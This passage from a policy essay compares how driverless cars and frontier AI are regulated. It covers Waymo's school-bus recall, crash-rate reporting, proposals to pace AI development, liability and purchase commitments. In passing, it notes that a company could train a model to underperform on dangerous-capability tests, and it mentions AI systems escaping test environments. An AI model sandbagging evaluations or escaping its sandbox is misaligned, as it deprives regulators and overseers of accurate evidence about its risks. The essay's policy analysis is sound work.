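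The fix also didn't stop the cars from passing buses. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up students. The car's system then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Changing the car's predictions could not have prevented this mistake, because the car had already stopped and the worker gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which makes human drivers a poor standard for judging Waymo's cars here.

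On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six.

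The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, because Waymo's cars drove far more miles after the fix than before. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and Waymo was driving roughly 2 million miles a week then, or 18 million in all. Between the fix and the end of June 2026, its cars drove well over 100 million miles. If the incidents were split evenly between the two periods, the rate per mile fell by more than 80%. If nine out of ten came after the fix, the rate didn't fall at all. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth, because NHTSA has kept the total hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

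St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer vacation and police don't see every violation.

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to pause its driverless cars during school-bus hours, which was an easy way to reduce the danger of cars illegally passing buses while engineers worked on the problem. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it refused the pause because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

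Waymo was more cautious about a fault on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put temporary measures in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the company restricted freeway driving again. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, after it had started updating the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

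A company may pull its cars back voluntarily, but a city can't count on that, so a permit could require a pause. If a fault kept recurring after the company said it had fixed it, the cars would have to avoid the situations where it occurs until someone outside the company had checked the fix. Keeping driverless taxis away from school routes for a few hours a day, for example, would give up very little of their safety benefit.

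### Counting crashes as the fleet grows

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers, but its president, David Harkey, said the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Because companies don't have to report their mileage, NHTSA may be unable to tell whether a rise in crashes comes from worse driving or more miles driven.

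The Institute's method of reading every crash description is also too slow for a large fleet. Its study covered only about 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, which would drive that far in less than three weeks if each drove 50,000 miles a year.

NHTSA can find some problems from crash reports. They helped prompt the agency's May 2026 investigation of Avride, another driverless-car company, after crashes in Texas. But reports of individual crashes are most useful for identifying obvious faults. A regulator needs to know the crash rate to notice that a whole fleet is gradually getting worse.

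Congress or NHTSA could fix much of this at little expense by making every company report its driverless miles each month, by city and type of road. Companies already have this information, and California collects some of it. Companies could also report serious traffic violations that don't cause a crash, such as passing a school bus or entering a closed lane. Waymo has published its mileage for years and is still the largest operator, which weakens any objection that rivals would learn from a company's figures.

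### Proposals to pace frontier AI

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to agree on than when to use it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make the leading AI companies assess their risks, admit outside testers, and have evaluators working inside the company. The law would let the government block a training run that looked too dangerous. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

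A fixed wait like this matters more the faster AI improves. Suppose each model takes six months to help build its successor. A 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle by half, to about nine months. If AI cut the six months to one, the same wait would quadruple the cycle, to about four months. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. If AI progress turned out to be slow, the rule would do little, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

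A week after the July letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that differ in what the government would measure.

| What the government would require | How companies might get around it, or how it might fail |
|---|---|
| A temporary pause, with all computing power going to outside customers | Companies could prepare training data beforehand and use it when the pause ended |
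| At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | A customer could secretly produce training data for the company, and safety research can also make AI more capable |
| No use of a model in AI research until about nine months after its training ends | Auditors would have to judge which work counts as AI research |
| A limit on the risk of catastrophe, as judged by independent assessors | The assessors could be wrong, or companies could put pressure on them |

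Under the second option, companies would publish the results and most of the code from research funded by their safety allowance. A company that used the allowance to improve its models would therefore be paying for research that its rivals got free. This means inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more powerful, which would be hard because much research does both. But researchers might avoid using their most advanced methods in published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that need it.

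The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option best in principle. A limit on computing power slows safe and dangerous work equally, while a limit on risk rewards a company for choosing a safer design. The group's example is a limit of about 1% a month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

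The group calls a 40% chance of losing control of AI enormously high, and compares it with the American limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It suggests the 40% limit because it thinks the risk at full speed would be higher, at 75%, and that a stricter American limit might let China take the lead. Anyone who finds a 40% risk unacceptable would have to support an international agreement, a much longer delay, or both.

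The group also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal the most advanced methods. This is probably true to some extent, but it becomes less true as Chinese companies get better at their own research, and it doesn't help if they overtake American ones.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford evaluators and safety reports much more easily than a new rival can, and the heads of several other large AI companies had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But they might well have supported it either to shut out competitors or because they were frightened of what they were building.

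The plan's details are better evidence than the motives behind it. Paperwork requirements tend to hurt small companies most. A wait before using the strongest model in research hurts whichever company has that model, often one of those asking for the rule. Congress could address much of Sacks's objection by applying the rules only above a very high level of computing power or ability, and by barring companies from choosing their own inspectors.

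The government could also abuse this much power. The AI Futures Project points out that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked. A limit on computing power would apply to all companies equally. This is a good reason to begin with cruder rules like that one, even if they reduce risk less efficiently.

### What regulators of frontier AI lack

Regulators can compare driverless cars with human drivers, and almost everyone agrees that doing better than human drivers counts in a fleet's favor. Frontier AI has benchmarks for particular jobs, such as diagnosing patients or writing software, but there is no human baseline for the risk of losing control of an AI system. The proposed limit of 1% a month is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and assessors would have to estimate whether a company met it.

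Crash counts are also hard to dispute, whereas a company could train an AI model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 has required AI companies to report some serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in January 2027. These reports could reveal a great deal about misuse and about systems that escape their test environments. But they can't be converted into a rate like crashes per mile, because AI use has no comparable unit. A million short chats and one agent working unsupervised for a week carry very different risks.

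The third tool is the power to recall. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to issue one, and California can suspend the company's permit. A frontier AI company can replace or switch off a model on its own computers, often within minutes. No American agency has a general power to make it do so, but the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market since August 2026. A recall would not work on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

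For extremely capable AI systems, regulators could copy some of the tools used for driverless cars, including incident reports, permission in stages and safety cases. The feedback that shows whether those tools are working would be the hardest part to copy. Injuries would probably reveal an error in Waymo's safety case within weeks, but the first clear evidence of an error in a safety case for an extremely capable AI system might come too late. This is a reason to require stronger evidence beforehand, and to have outside evaluators who can see what a company is doing before it releases anything.

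### Who pays for the harm

Liability can slow a technology down or speed it up, depending on who has to pay. If a driverless-car company pays for the injuries its cars cause, it gains by making them safer, and regulators don't have to work out how. The company is also the obvious party to hold responsible, because it owns the cars, writes the software and employs the remote staff. The SELF DRIVE draft includes a sentence that would treat the driving system as the driver, though it is in brackets, which means the wording isn't settled. Because software can't pay damages, treating it as the driver would be a bad idea unless the law also made a particular company liable.

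Human drivers often don't pay for all the harm they do. California requires a driverless-car company to be able to cover $5 million in claims, but lets an ordinary driver carry only $30,000 of insurance for one person's injuries. At Waymo's crash rates, a driverless mile causes about 10 cents of harm and a human-driven mile about 74 cents. Making the company pay for its harm while human drivers avoid paying for much of theirs discourages the safer option. Higher insurance requirements for human drivers would speed up the adoption of driverless cars, but would also be hard on poorer drivers.

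Taxi and ride-hail drivers had more to do with the defeats in New York, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C., than injury lawyers did. Timothy Carney blames the lawyers in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026), arguing that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is the industry that profits from crashes. Injury lawyers would lose business if crashes fell by 80%, but their demand that victims be able to sue is compatible with having more driverless cars, and it may make the public more willing to accept them.

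Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage:

Expected harm: 0.01 × $50 trillion = $500 billion

Expected payment: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The company would bear only 2% of the expected harm, so even very strict liability would leave it far too willing to take the risk. Compulsory insurance would help a little. American nuclear plants each carry about $500 million of cover and share further losses through a common pool, but the pool has a limit too. Liability works well for harms such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or an agent emptying someone's bank account, but for the largest risks, a government has to act before the harm happens.

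### Paying for the technologies people want

Governments can also speed up a technology by promising to buy it before it exists. Under an advance purchase commitment, a government agrees to pay a set price for a future product if it meets a stated standard. Companies take the risk of failure, and taxpayers owe nothing if none of them succeeds.

The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that kills many young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries at a low price. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that over 150 million children were immunized, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The companies had already done much of the research by 2009, so this is better evidence that a commitment can increase supply than that it can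 produce an invention. Some of those children would eventually have been vaccinated without the commitment.

A city could use the same method to get driverless taxis that carry wheelchairs. The revised D.C. bill would have set companies a deadline for providing them, according to Rogers. A purchase commitment might achieve this without causing companies to leave or stay away. Suppose a transit agency pays $60 for each trip it provides to a disabled passenger. It could promise to buy 100,000 driverless trips a year for five years at $40 each, from any company whose vehicles had a good enough safety record. The company would have $20 million of guaranteed sales, and the agency would save $10 million. The agency would have to keep paying for some human drivers, because some passengers need a person to help them to the door.

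For AI, a public health system could promise to buy a diagnostic program that improved patients' health in a clinical trial. Paying for high test scores instead would mostly produce programs that score well, whether or not they help patients. Governments could make similar commitments for better methods of detecting engineered viruses, or for software that finds and repairs security flaws. Supporters of differential technology development want protective technologies like these developed first, but private customers may pay too little for them because much of the benefit goes to other people.

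Governments can also use purchasing to slow a technology down. A government could refuse to buy from any frontier company that kept out independent evaluators, and it might not need a new law to do so. The threat would work best while public contracts made up a large part of the company's income and the government still had other suppliers. Once an army or a health service depended on one company's model, officials would find it much harder to stop buying from that company.
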